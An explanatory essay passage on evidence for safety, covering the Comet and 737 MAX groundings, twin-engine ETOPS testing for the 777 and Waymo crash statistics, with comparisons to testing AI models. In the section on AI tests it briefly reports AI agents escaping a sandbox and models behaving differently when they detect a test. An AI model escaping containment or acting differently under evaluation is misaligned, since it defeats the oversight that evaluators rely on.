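That is a favourable case, with the same car on the same streets in an easier season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), other research carries evidence over to a modified vehicle but has to assume that the change was an improvement. That assumption may not hold for an AI model that can do things its predecessor could not.

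The same paper describes a more modest use of a clean record, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. An operator starts with limited use and expands as the clean record grows. At each stage the operator needs confidence only about a limited period ahead, not the system's whole life. This keeps the risk low while there is still little evidence.

### When a clean record tells little

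All these calculations assume that the experience comes from the same system in the same conditions, and that each trial is independent of the others. A software update or a new group of users can make the old hours irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to use a record from one environment to predict reliability in another.

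Independence is easier to overlook. If a million test runs consist of 10,000 situations repeated 100 times each, and the software always responds to a situation the same way, the testers have only 10,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 100 times higher than they think. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier results in which even small departures from independence had a significant effect.

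*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, under some weak prior beliefs, more failure-free runs can reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. Even a good system should fail eventually if its runs are independent. If it never fails, the assessor may start to suspect that each run largely repeats the last, in which case a worse system could produce the same record.

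## Two jets grounded after early crashes: the Comet and the 737 MAX

By April 1954, two Comets had burst in mid-air after only 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Their British maker, de Havilland, had expected each aircraft to make about 10,000 flights in its life. A test had seemed to prove the jet safe, because by September 1953 the company's engineers had pressurised a section of the cabin 18,000 times before the metal cracked.

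The Comet was the world's first jet airliner. British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state airline, began carrying passengers in it on 2 May 1952. On 10 January 1954, a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. On 8 April, another broke up near Naples, killing 21. Lord Cohen, a judge, led the public inquiry, and his findings appear in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955).

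### The test that misled de Havilland

The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to hold in about 8¼ pounds per square inch of pressure, roughly 50 percent more than usual. The rules required a cabin designed to withstand twice its working pressure. De Havilland knew that it was going beyond anyone's experience, so it designed for two and a half times and tested more than the rules required. It raised a test section to double the working pressure without breaking it.

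Metal that can carry a steady load may crack under a smaller one applied thousands of times. This is called fatigue, and an aircraft cabin is exposed to it because it is pressurised and depressurised on every flight. Until about the middle of 1952, designers and regulators believed that a cabin that survived double its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service. When officials began drafting fatigue requirements, de Havilland went back to its test section and pressurised it thousands more times, until it cracked at the corner of a window. The section had survived so many cycles by then that the company thought the Comet had ample margin.

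But the earlier strength test had changed the metal. At normal pressure, the stress at the edge of a window corner was about 43,000 pounds per square inch, two-thirds of what the alloy could bear. The test doubled the pressure, which should have doubled the stress and broken the metal, but the metal at the corner stretched slightly and stayed stretched. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched part, so later pressurisations put less stress on it. Engineers call this cold-working, and it can make metal more resistant to fatigue. The Comets in airline service had not had the same treatment, so their window corners wore out much sooner.

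De Havilland's calculations had not revealed the danger because they gave an average stress over two or three inches of metal, about 28,000 pounds per square inch, and cracks start where the stress is highest. The test section was also only part of a cabin, and the stiff wall closing its open end was near the windows and may have altered the stresses there.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the earlier loading might have lengthened the section's life, but he thought 18,000 cycles was so far beyond what the aircraft needed that the effect didn't matter. Cohen found this reasonable given what engineers knew then. But the company had tested only one specimen. The experts advising Cohen said that when stresses are high, supposedly identical structures can vary in fatigue life by at least nine to one. If the specimen had been among the strongest, the weakest cabins might have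 failed after 2,000 flights, even if cold-working had not lengthened the specimen's life.

The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study for engineers, says the accidents had no precursors because the technology was so new. But the crack that appeared at a window corner of the test section four months before the Elba crash was arguably a precursor. De Havilland paid attention to the number of cycles rather than to where the metal had failed.

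### Back in the air without a cause

BOAC stopped its Comet passenger services the day after the Elba crash. A committee of engineers from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, then looked for anything that could have caused the crash. They considered vibration in the control surfaces, faults in the flying controls, gusts, engine fires and fatigue in the wings. Their best guess was still fire, and they had no particular reason to suspect the cabin's main structure, because the 18,000 cycles seemed to rule out fatigue there.

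They ordered a long list of modifications. The chairman of the Air Registration Board wrote that these were meant "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". The government's safety advisers admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation, but saw no justification for special restrictions. Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March 1954, 16 days before the Naples crash.

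The aircraft lost at Naples had received the modifications. On 15 February engineers had also tested its cabin at a third above normal pressure, and it passed. Like the original strength test, this showed that the cabin could withstand the pressure once, but not how many more flights it could make.

When the decision was made to resume flights, the Royal Navy had not yet recovered the front of the Elba aircraft's cabin. It reached investigators on 15 April, a week after the second crash. Officials had not expected to recover much from the sea, but by the end of August salvage crews had raised about 70 percent of the aircraft by weight. BOAC could have waited for more evidence, although it didn't know in March how much there would be.

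A crash in May 1953 may have been an even earlier warning. A Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. An Indian court concluded that severe gusts or the pilot's handling of the controls had overloaded the aircraft. The government's advisers could not rule out that the crash had the same cause as the one off Elba, but Cohen saw no sufficient reason to reject the Indian finding, and the official cause has never changed.

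### The water tank and the Comet 4

After Naples, BOAC again stopped flying Comets and the government withdrew their certificate of airworthiness. This grounded the Comet, meaning that the type could not fly until someone had dealt with the fault. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough, took over the investigation. Both aircraft had broken up near the top of their climb, and the modifications seemed to have ruled out many other explanations, so on 18 April its director decided to test a whole cabin for fatigue.

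Engineers put a Comet in a tank, filled both the tank and the cabin with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight. They also bent the wings to imitate gusts. A cabin pressurized with air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. Water hardly compresses, so a failure would leave the cabin mostly intact and show where the crack had begun.

This Comet had already made 1,230 pressurised flights with BOAC. In the tank, its cabin failed at the corner of a window after the equivalent of another 1,830 flights. The test had started in early June, and by 6 July the investigators had redirected the search for wreckage in response to the failure. The tank had therefore produced more pressure cycles in about a month than the Elba aircraft had gone through in 20 months of service.

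The total of 3,060 flights was still more than twice what the Elba aircraft had made and over three times the Naples figure. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, doubted that two aircraft would both fail so much earlier. But the spread was well within the nine-to-one variation, the tank test left out vibration and other loads that would have shortened a cabin's life in service, and Tye could not suggest another cause. In August investigators received a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof that showed signs of fatigue beside a small aerial window. Cohen concluded that fatigue had burst that aircraft's cabin. Too little of the Naples aircraft had been recovered for him to be certain, though the same explanation fitted.

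Finding the cause therefore took about seven months from the first crash, and fixing the aircraft took much longer. De Havilland proposed thicker metal for the cabin and redesigned windows and other openings. The minister told the British parliament that he accepted all of Cohen's recommendations, but that the original Comets would need extensive and costly changes before airlines could use them again (Hansard, 1955). The original Comets never returned to airline service. The redesigned Comet 4 began carrying passengers in 1958, more than four years after the Elba crash.

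According to the FAA, the whole industry learned from the Comet how pressurised cabins wear out. Other manufacturers could use the lesson because every pressurised airliner has windows and doors. From July 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been strength-tested. Boeing and other companies designed their early jets so that if one part cracked, others would carry the load.

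### What MCAS did

By 2017 Boeing had far more experience to draw on. Airlines had been flying its 737 since 1968, and the 737 MAX was the latest version. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, and airlines began flying it that May, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

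Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing had added to the 737 for the MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose was already high, they tended to push it higher, which could lead to a stall. To counteract this, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down if a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this without any command from the pilots.

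MCAS took its reading from a single sensor. On the Lion Air flight the reading was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the pilots lost control. Boeing's engineers had known that the software could activate repeatedly, but assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it after the first time. An audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, found that the engineers therefore didn't classify the failure as catastrophic, which left them free to rely on one sensor. The fail-safe principle would have ruled out a single sensor if the failure had been classified as catastrophic.

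The 737's fifty-year record could not test that assumption about pilots. Older 737s did not have MCAS, so a broken sensor of this kind could give false warnings but could not make MCAS push the nose down. The MAX's pilot manual did not mention the system, so even very experienced crews might not know it existed. Good Morning America reported that the pilots in both crashes also had to deal with many other alarms.

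Regulators relied too heavily on the old record. The FAA approved the MAX partly as a familiar aircraft, without properly examining what was new in it. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. Boeing also changed MCAS during development. FAA test pilots knew about the change in 2016, but it was played down in briefings to other officials. According to the audit, quoted in The Columbian, the agency's engineers did not fully understand the software until after the Lion Air crash.

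### The estimate of fifteen crashes

Diagnosis was much faster than it had been for the Comet. DW's *US Congress slams Boeing in searing 737 MAX report* (2020) recounts that Boeing at first pointed to human error. But the flight recorder showed the bad sensor readings and the repeated nose-down commands. Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on how to respond to them, and the FAA followed with an emergency directive that didn't mention MCAS. Boeing also began work on a software change.

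In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a change to the software, the MAX fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years. It let the MAX keep flying, with the directive as a stopgap until the new software was ready.

The FAA's estimate makes the decision look less reckless than it does in hindsight. Fifteen crashes in 45 years averages one every three years, or an 11 percent chance of a crash in any 19 weeks. The estimate implied an even lower risk for the next few months, because the fleet was still much smaller than it would become. Regulators often let aircraft fly for a limited time with a known fault, because grounding a type is expensive and pilots can sometimes manage the fault safely.

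The MAX's short operating record was more worrying, with one crash in 17 months of service. Projecting that rate forward gives a 22 percent chance of another crash within 19 weeks, even without allowing for the growth of the fleet. One crash is a poor basis for a forecast, but it was the best evidence available of how airline crews coped when MCAS went wrong. The FAA's estimate had to include some judgement about how pilots would react, and a later review by the Department of Transportation found that the agency lacked usable data on pilot reactions. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the FAA's guidance for such estimates was also about ten years old.

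The FAA also had a reason to ground the MAX that did not depend on a forecast. The Lion Air crash had shown that one faulty sensor could lead to the loss of an aircraft, a risk the FAA would not have accepted in a new design. But the MAX was already in service, and the FAA accepted the risk temporarily, relying on pilots to handle the failure. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came 19 weeks after the Lion Air crash.

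Even then the FAA waited three days, until 13 March, to ground the MAX. It had received some flight data on 11 March, but officials found the data too crude to compare with the Lion Air records, and other information suggested that MCAS might not have been involved (Airliner Watch (2023)). They required proof that the two crashes had the same cause before stopping flights, although they already knew of a fault that could have caused both.

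The 737 MAX grounding lasted about 20 months in the United States, until November 2020. The software changes took time partly because reviews after the crashes identified seven safety issues. Boeing also submitted a new design in which two flight control computers work at the same time, and this needed several rounds of testing for failures, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The plane returned to service just over two years after the first crash.

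### How bad the early record was

By the usual estimate, the MAX made about 500,000 flights before it was grounded. Two fatal accidents in that many flights is a rate of four per million, nearly 30 times the recent average of 0.14 for third-generation jets. If it actually made 700,000 flights, the rate would still be 2.9.

Two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95 percent range runs from about 0.5 to 14 fatal accidents per million flights. But bad luck is unlikely to explain them. If the MAX had been as safe as the average third-generation jet, the chance of two or more fatal accidents in 500,000 flights would have been about 0.2 percent.

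The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, 45 percent of the 770 aviation deaths in 2018 and the first months of 2019, although the MAX made only about 1 percent of the world's jet flights. A briefing paper for a hearing in the US House of Representatives (2019) gives the totals as 561 deaths in 2018 and 209 in the first months of 2019.

The Comet's record was far worse. Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours by April 1954. The two lost aircraft had averaged about three hours per pressurised flight, so the fleet had probably made around 8,300 flights. Two losses to fatigue in that many flights is about 240 per million, a hundred times the rate first-generation jets eventually reached.

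### Exposure, repair and the life of the design

| | Comet | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Flights before the grounding | About 8,300 | About 500,000 |
| Time from first crash to second | 88 days | 132 days |
| Time from first crash to return with a remedy | More than four years | About two years |
| Planned life | About ten years per aircraft | About 45 years for the fleet |

The MAX had about 60 times the Comet's exposure, but total flights are a poor measure of relevant experience for either aircraft. Fatigue depends on how many pressurised flights each cabin has made. In July 1953 no Comet had made more than about 800, so the fleet's record could not show what would happen after 1,000, however many aircraft it included. For the MAX, the relevant measure was how often airline crews had faced a false MCAS activation. A Lion Air crew had survived one on the same aircraft the day before it crashed,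 but almost no other flight had tested Boeing's assumption about pilots.

In both cases the second crash came before anyone had fixed the cause of the first. BOAC stopped flying its Comets after the Elba crash, but resumed flights before investigators knew the cause. Boeing and the FAA had a good diagnosis within weeks, but kept the MAX flying while the repair was under way. Grounding each aircraft until it was fixed would have prevented the second crash. It would also have meant years without the aircraft, and the decision-makers did not know how long the repair would take.

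Grounding an aircraft prevents more deaths while engineers investigate, but it also stops them from learning from regular service, so they need other evidence. For the Comet, they used wreckage and water-tank tests, and for the MAX, they used flight recorders, simulators and test flights. This worked because engineers could reproduce each failure once they suspected its cause.

It also helped that Boeing expected the MAX to fly for decades, which made two years of repair short by comparison. The MAX had no further fatal crash in the five years to the end of 2025. The original Comets did not have decades of service ahead of them, so the remedy benefited only later aircraft.

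### Were they exceptions?

Most new airliners don't have two fatal crashes in their first two years. The Boeing 777 flew for 18 years before a passenger died in a crash, and the 787 for more than 13. The Airbus A380 has had no fatal accident since it entered service in 2007. The Comet and the MAX are famous because of their early crashes, so they don't show how often new types crash early.

But other types did have a bad start. The Lockheed Electra, a propeller airliner, began service in January 1959. One lost a wing in flight that September and another the following March, before engineers worked out that vibration in the engine mountings was spreading to the wings. The Boeing 727 entered service in February 1964 and had four fatal crashes between August 1965 and February 1966, all during approaches to land. It then flew for decades with a much better record, partly because airlines trained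 crews not to descend too fast.

The DC-10's cargo door failed once without deaths before it caused a fatal crash. In June 1972, less than a year after the type entered service, a door blew open over Ontario and damaged the controls, but the crew landed safely. The industry then knew what was wrong, and the manufacturer asked airlines to modify the door, but the FAA left this voluntary. In March 1974, 21 months after the Ontario failure, the door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 without the full modification blew open near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

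Early disasters seem to have become less common since then, which fits the idea that manufacturers learned from the earlier types. But a crash-free start is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the 3/*n* calculation, a new type would need about 21 million flights without a fatal accident to establish with 95 percent confidence that it was as safe as the average third-generation jet. Even if the MAX had made its first 500,000 flights without a crash, its underlying rate could still have been six crashes per million flights.

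In January 2013, batteries on two Boeing 787s overheated within ten days of each other, one on the ground in Boston and one in flight over Japan. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded the type the same day as the second failure. It flew again after about three months, before anyone had established why the battery cells had short-circuited. The Comet had also returned to service before the cause of its crashes was known, in March 1954, with fixes based on guesses. Boeing went further by enclosing each battery in a steel box vented to the outside, so that a fire would do little harm whatever started it.

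## Twin-engine ocean flights: when tests replaced years in service

In May 1995, before any airline had put the twin-engine Boeing 777 into service, the FAA allowed it to fly routes up to three hours from the nearest airport. The Associated Press, in *Boeing 777 Clears Key Hurdle*, reported that earlier types had needed two years of service to earn this permission. For the 777, the FAA accepted a test programme instead.

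### The 60-minute rule

From 1953, American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at the speed they could fly on one engine. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, attributes the rule to unreliable piston engines, which in 1952 failed about once every 4,000 hours. A twin can fly on one engine, so the danger was that the second engine would also fail before the crew could land.

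Suppose each engine fails λ times per hour on average, and the crew need *T* hours to reach the nearest airport after one fails. Either engine can fail first, so a first failure occurs 2λ times per flight hour. The chance that the other engine fails during this diversion is about λ*T*. The crew therefore lose both engines about 2λ²*T* times per flight hour. With λ at 1/4,000 and *T* at one hour, that is once in eight million flight hours, which is also DeSantis's figure. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would have one double engine failure every 16 years on average.

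Doubling the diversion time doubles this risk, but halving the failure rate cuts it by three-quarters, because the risk depends on the square of the failure rate. Jet engines proved much more reliable than piston engines, so a twin-engine jet could fly further from an airport than a piston twin and still be safer. Defense Daily reports that the FAA would accept at most 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for flights up to 180 minutes from an airport, and that airlines later achieved a rate of about 0.01.

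| | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Hours on one engine | Flight hours per loss of both engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston twin, 1952 | 0.25 | 1 | 8 million |
| Jet at the limit for 120 minutes | 0.05 | 2 | 100 million |
| Jet at the limit for 180 minutes | 0.02 | 3 | 420 million |
| Jet at the rate later achieved | 0.01 | 3 | 1.7 billion |

These figures cover only independent failures, and assume that the aircraft is always as far from an airport as the rules allow.

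In 1980 Boeing asked the FAA to relax the rule for twin-engine planes such as its new 767, which had the range to cross the Atlantic. Lynn Helms, who headed the agency until January 1984, told Boeing it would be "a cold day in hell" before he agreed. He worried less about the engines than about whether one engine could power the electrical, hydraulic and de-icing systems. Boeing added a fourth generator and better fire suppression in the cargo holds, and these changes reportedly persuaded him.

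### Earning permission in service

The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) set out how an airline could get permission to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. These flights became known as extended operations, or ETOPS. The FAA wanted the chance of losing both engines from independent causes to be at most one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) per hour. By the formula above, engines with 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours just meet that target on a two-hour diversion. DeSantis gives 0.05 as the limit for 120 minutes, and it remains in the current regulation, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. In December 1988, new FAA guidance allowed 180 minutes for engines with a shutdown rate of 0.02.

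Before judging an engine on a particular aircraft type, the FAA normally wanted the world's airlines to have run it for 250,000 engine hours, or 125,000 flight hours on a twin. An engine type at the 0.05 limit would shut down about 12 times in that period, and one at the 0.02 limit about five times. Demonstrating the 10⁻⁸ target directly would take 300 million flight hours without a double failure, by the 3/*n* calculation. The FAA could make its judgement after far fewer hours because single shutdowns are much more common than double failures.

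Five shutdowns are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as 0.047, the top of the 95 percent range. At that rate, the risk on a three-hour diversion would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, only slightly above the target.

FAA specialists also examined every significant engine failure and checked that the manufacturer had fixed its cause. Each airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft and engine before it could apply for 120 minutes, and another year at that level before it could have 180. If reliability slipped and the airline did not correct the problem, the FAA could withdraw permission.

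Airline service exposed problems that an engine test might have missed. Between May 1985 and December 1986, airlines made 13,000 extended flights, of which 21 turned back or diverted. In three cases, crews had to shut down an engine because maintenance problems had left it short of oil. In one of these, mechanics had not tightened a part on a gearbox. An FAA official admitted that the number of engine problems in the first six months had surprised him a little.

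### When both engines fail together

The formula works only if the two engines fail independently. In the summer of 1983, two 767s lost both engines within about a month of each other. An Air Canada crew ran out of fuel because of a unit-conversion error, and the captain glided the plane to a former air force base. A United Airlines crew shut down both engines when they overheated during a descent through thunderstorms, then restarted them. By July 1984, the world's 767s had flown about 235,000 hours, or 470,000 engine hours. At the FAA's target rate, about 0.002 double failures would be expected in that time.

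Richard Taylor, a Boeing vice president, pointed out that running out of fuel stops every engine, however many the aircraft has. This is a fair defence of twins against larger aircraft, but it also means that the formula understates the danger. The FAA set numerical targets only for independent failures. It dealt with failures that had a shared cause through design reviews, maintenance rules and crew training, and let its analysts assume a higher failure rate for the second engine.

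Testing still missed some problems that could affect both engines at once. In January 2008, more than 12 years after the 777 entered service, ice in the fuel system of a British Airways 777 restricted the flow of fuel to both engines as it approached Heathrow. The plane came down just short of the runway, and nobody died.

### A thousand flights without passengers

Boeing wanted the 777 to have 180-minute approval from its first day in service. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) acknowledged that past aircraft had generally needed a period of airline service to reveal problems that certification tests missed. The FAA was willing to accept a substitute because some recent aircraft had been very reliable from the start. Boeing had to meet five requirements:

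- **Design:** Engineers had to prevent engine shutdowns. Earlier rules had only required that the aircraft could survive one.
- **Lessons from earlier aircraft:** Boeing had to review the problems its previous aircraft had experienced and show what it had done to prevent each one on the 777.
- **Testing:** One engine of each type had to complete 3,000 simulated flights on the ground. A complete aircraft with each engine type then had to make at least 1,000 flights, half of them with a well-worn engine. Crews and mechanics had to follow the manuals that airlines would use.
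- **Reliability during the tests:** Failures had to be of the same kinds, and about as frequent, as on twins that already had 180-minute approval.
- **Tracking problems:** Boeing had to fix every problem that could affect the safety of extended flights before approval, and keep reporting new ones for at least the first 250,000 engine hours in service.

Boeing also had to run an engine of each type on the ground, keeping its total use above that of the most heavily used engine in any airline's fleet. Wear would then probably appear in the ground engine first. If the tests revealed a fault that needed a major redesign, the FAA could delay approval or grant a shorter diversion time.

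The FAA chose 3,000 cycles because 99 percent of the problems that had caused shutdowns on earlier extended-range twins had appeared by then. But those problems had appeared across whole fleets, and Boeing would test only one engine of each type. If a fault affects one engine in 20 within 3,000 cycles, a test of one engine has a 95 percent chance of missing it. The FAA answered that most reliability problems came from basic mistakes in design or manufacturing, which thorough testing could find, and that random failures contributed little.

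The flight test was also far too short to measure the shutdown rate. If its 1,000 flights lasted two hours each, the aircraft's two engines ran for a combined 4,000 hours. An engine type that just met the 0.02 limit would have a 92 percent chance of completing the test without a shutdown, but one with five times that shutdown rate would still have a 67 percent chance. The FAA agreed that its tests could not establish a failure rate with much confidence, so it didn't set a numerical limit for them. It relied instead on a pattern from earlier programmes, in which aircraft with few design problems during testing usually had few in service.

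### The objections

Seven people or organisations commented on the proposal, and two opposed granting 180 minutes before any airline service. One opponent would have allowed 120 minutes at first, then 180 after 20,000 engine hours for an engine derived from an earlier model or 50,000 for a new one. The FAA replied that the five requirements together made up for the missing experience, although none would have been enough alone.

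Another commenter argued that no completely new combination of aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough for 180 minutes when it entered service. The FAA disagreed, citing the Airbus A320. Four months after the A320 entered service, its engines had 0.14 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, seven times the limit, and the rate took 16 months to fall to 0.02. But there had been only two shutdowns in two years, and the early rate came from one shutdown in about 7,000 engine hours. An engine that met the limit would have a 13 percent chance of at least one shutdown in that time. The later record supports the FAA's view, provided nobody had improved the engine in the meantime.

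European regulators were more cautious. According to Norris, a reporter for FlightGlobal, they had said they would grant no more than 120 minutes when the 777 entered service, and they wanted 50,000 engine hours before allowing 180 minutes for the version with General Electric engines.

### The record since 1995

By December 2011 the 777 had made more than two million extended flights, according to Boeing (2011). The FAA had by then approved some versions to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport. On one of these extended flights, in March 2003, a bearing failed in an engine of a United Airlines 777 over the Pacific. Although the test programme had not prevented the failure, the crew flew on the other engine for 177 minutes, nearly the full 180 allowed, and landed safely in Hawaii.

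DeSantis wrote in 2013 that no extended flight had ever been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. He did not count the British Airways accident, because it happened during landing. Boeing's twins had made more than seven million extended flights by late 2011, according to AINonline's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011). If those flights averaged eight hours, a clean record would put the risk of a loss below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That limit is five times the FAA's target, so even this many flights could not show directly that the target had been met.

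The 777's early safety record is even weaker evidence that the tests had worked. Suppose airlines flew it for 400,000 hours on 180-minute routes in its first two years. Even if its engines had failed ten times as often as the limit allowed, the chance that any of those flights would lose both engines to independent failures would have been about 10 percent. The low rate of single-engine shutdowns among twins in general is better evidence that engine makers and airlines had the problem under control.

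The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) turned the agency's guidance into regulations. Many of these also cover passenger aircraft with three or four engines, which face some of the same dangers on long routes, such as fires in the cargo hold.

### Could AI tests do the same job?

The 777's tests were credible partly because engineers already knew a lot about how engines fail. The FAA based the mix of test flights on the conditions that had caused trouble in service. AI developers can test a new model for the failures of earlier ones in the same way, for example by checking its sandbox for the leaks that let OpenAI's agents out. They can run a thousand trials in a day, whereas Boeing's thousand flights took about seven months, but that speed helps only if the trials include the conditions that cause failures.

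The FAA accepted that past experience may not apply to a design that differs enough from earlier ones, although it thought general lessons could still help. Boeing designed the 787 for extended flights from the start, yet its new lithium-ion batteries led regulators to ground it in 2013. DeSantis concluded that regulators should scrutinise any novel technology in aircraft the way they had scrutinised engines for extended flights. An AI model with new abilities is more like those batteries than like the 777's engines, which were similar enough to earlier designs for past failures to be a useful guide.

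The FAA also had a good precursor to measure. Engine shutdowns are easy to recognise and usually harmless, and a simple formula relates their rate to the chance of losing both engines. Developers can count an AI agent's unauthorised actions, but they have no comparable formula for estimating the chance of a catastrophe from that count.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, are a poor substitute. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, argue that scores become misleading once developers optimise for them. They cite earlier work on test questions leaking into training data and on the manipulation of public rankings. Unlike an engine, an AI model can learn test questions in advance, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

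Keeping the questions secret may not fully solve this. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of six AI developers and compared public benchmarks with private ones. Private benchmarks brought scores closer to user satisfaction in most cases, but further from it in a few. The researchers chose many of the simulation's assumptions by hand and present its results as hypotheses. They also measured satisfaction rather than safety, and a model can please its users and still be dangerous. The simulation is a reason to check what a private test measures, but it doesn't estimate how much danger the test would miss.

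The conditions an AI test should cover are also harder to specify. *The Right Stuff for AI*, a 2023 article by O'Connor, a former flight test engineer, explains that flight testers begin with the conditions they understand best and move step by step towards the aircraft's limits. An AI model's limits are harder to define, and the same input can produce different outputs. O'Connor did not know whether this difficulty was inherent in AI or came from a lack of measuring tools and experience. If tools and experience are lacking, AI tests could become more like the 777's, but developers would need time to build them up.

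Permission to use a model is easy to withdraw if it runs on the developer's own servers, but nobody can recall a model once its files are on other people's computers. The FAA made the decision on the 777 and did not profit from the flights. Dave and colleagues note that frontier developers have tied their own release decisions to internal limits on what a model can do, so the company judging the evidence also earns money from the release.

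Withdrawing permission also works only if a warning comes before the disaster. If the 777's engines had proved unreliable, the FAA would probably have seen several flights lose one engine before any flight lost both, and each of those crews could have landed on the other engine.

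## Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis have the most airliner-like safety record of any AI system in everyday public use. The cars do one job on streets Waymo has mapped, and the company counts every mile. Police records of how often human drivers crash in the same places provide a benchmark.

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of 2015, its test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over. Cars with a safety driver covered 6.1 million miles in 2019 alone. Cars without one drove only 65,000 miles between January 2019 and September 2020, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*. In February 2023, about 14 years after the project began, Waymo announced its first million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles with no human driver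 (Waymo, 2023).

Growth since then has been much faster. Waymo's public safety data hub lists 271.3 million rider-only miles through the end of June 2026, 89 percent of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco area. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the pace at about 50 million miles a quarter, which would bring the total to roughly 350 million by early December. Waymo doesn't publish the exact size of its fleet, but Bloomberg estimates cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* add up to more than 3,600 cars in 13 metropolitan areas.

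### Compared with human drivers

The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers the first 56.7 million rider-only miles, to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that American law requires driverless-car operators to file. They built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven, matching it to Waymo's locations, road types and vehicle type. They also gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city.

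Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with serious injuries and with airbag deployments than human drivers did. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those that injured someone were 96 percent rarer (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). Kusano and colleagues sorted the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse.

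Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with injuries over that distance, and Waymo had about 183, or 82 percent fewer. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is between about 85 and 99 percent if the benchmark is right.

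| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. The counts cover crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can only partly prevent by driving carefully.

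### Is the benchmark fair?

Waymo's own researchers did this work, and the company supplied the mileage. Outsiders can check most of the rest, because Waymo publishes the data behind its results and the regulator holds the crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses no mileage data and instead compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars from all operators with the mix among human drivers. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, but intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes, as one would expect from Waymo's results.

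The size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's injury crash rates are similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56). The reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco but 71 percent in Phoenix, because San Francisco's benchmark is more than three times as high as Phoenix's.

Waymo also raises the injury rate for human drivers to account for crashes not reported to the police, which it assumes are 32 percent of the total. Waymo accepts that this national estimate may not fit each city. Without the adjustment, the overall reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 percent.

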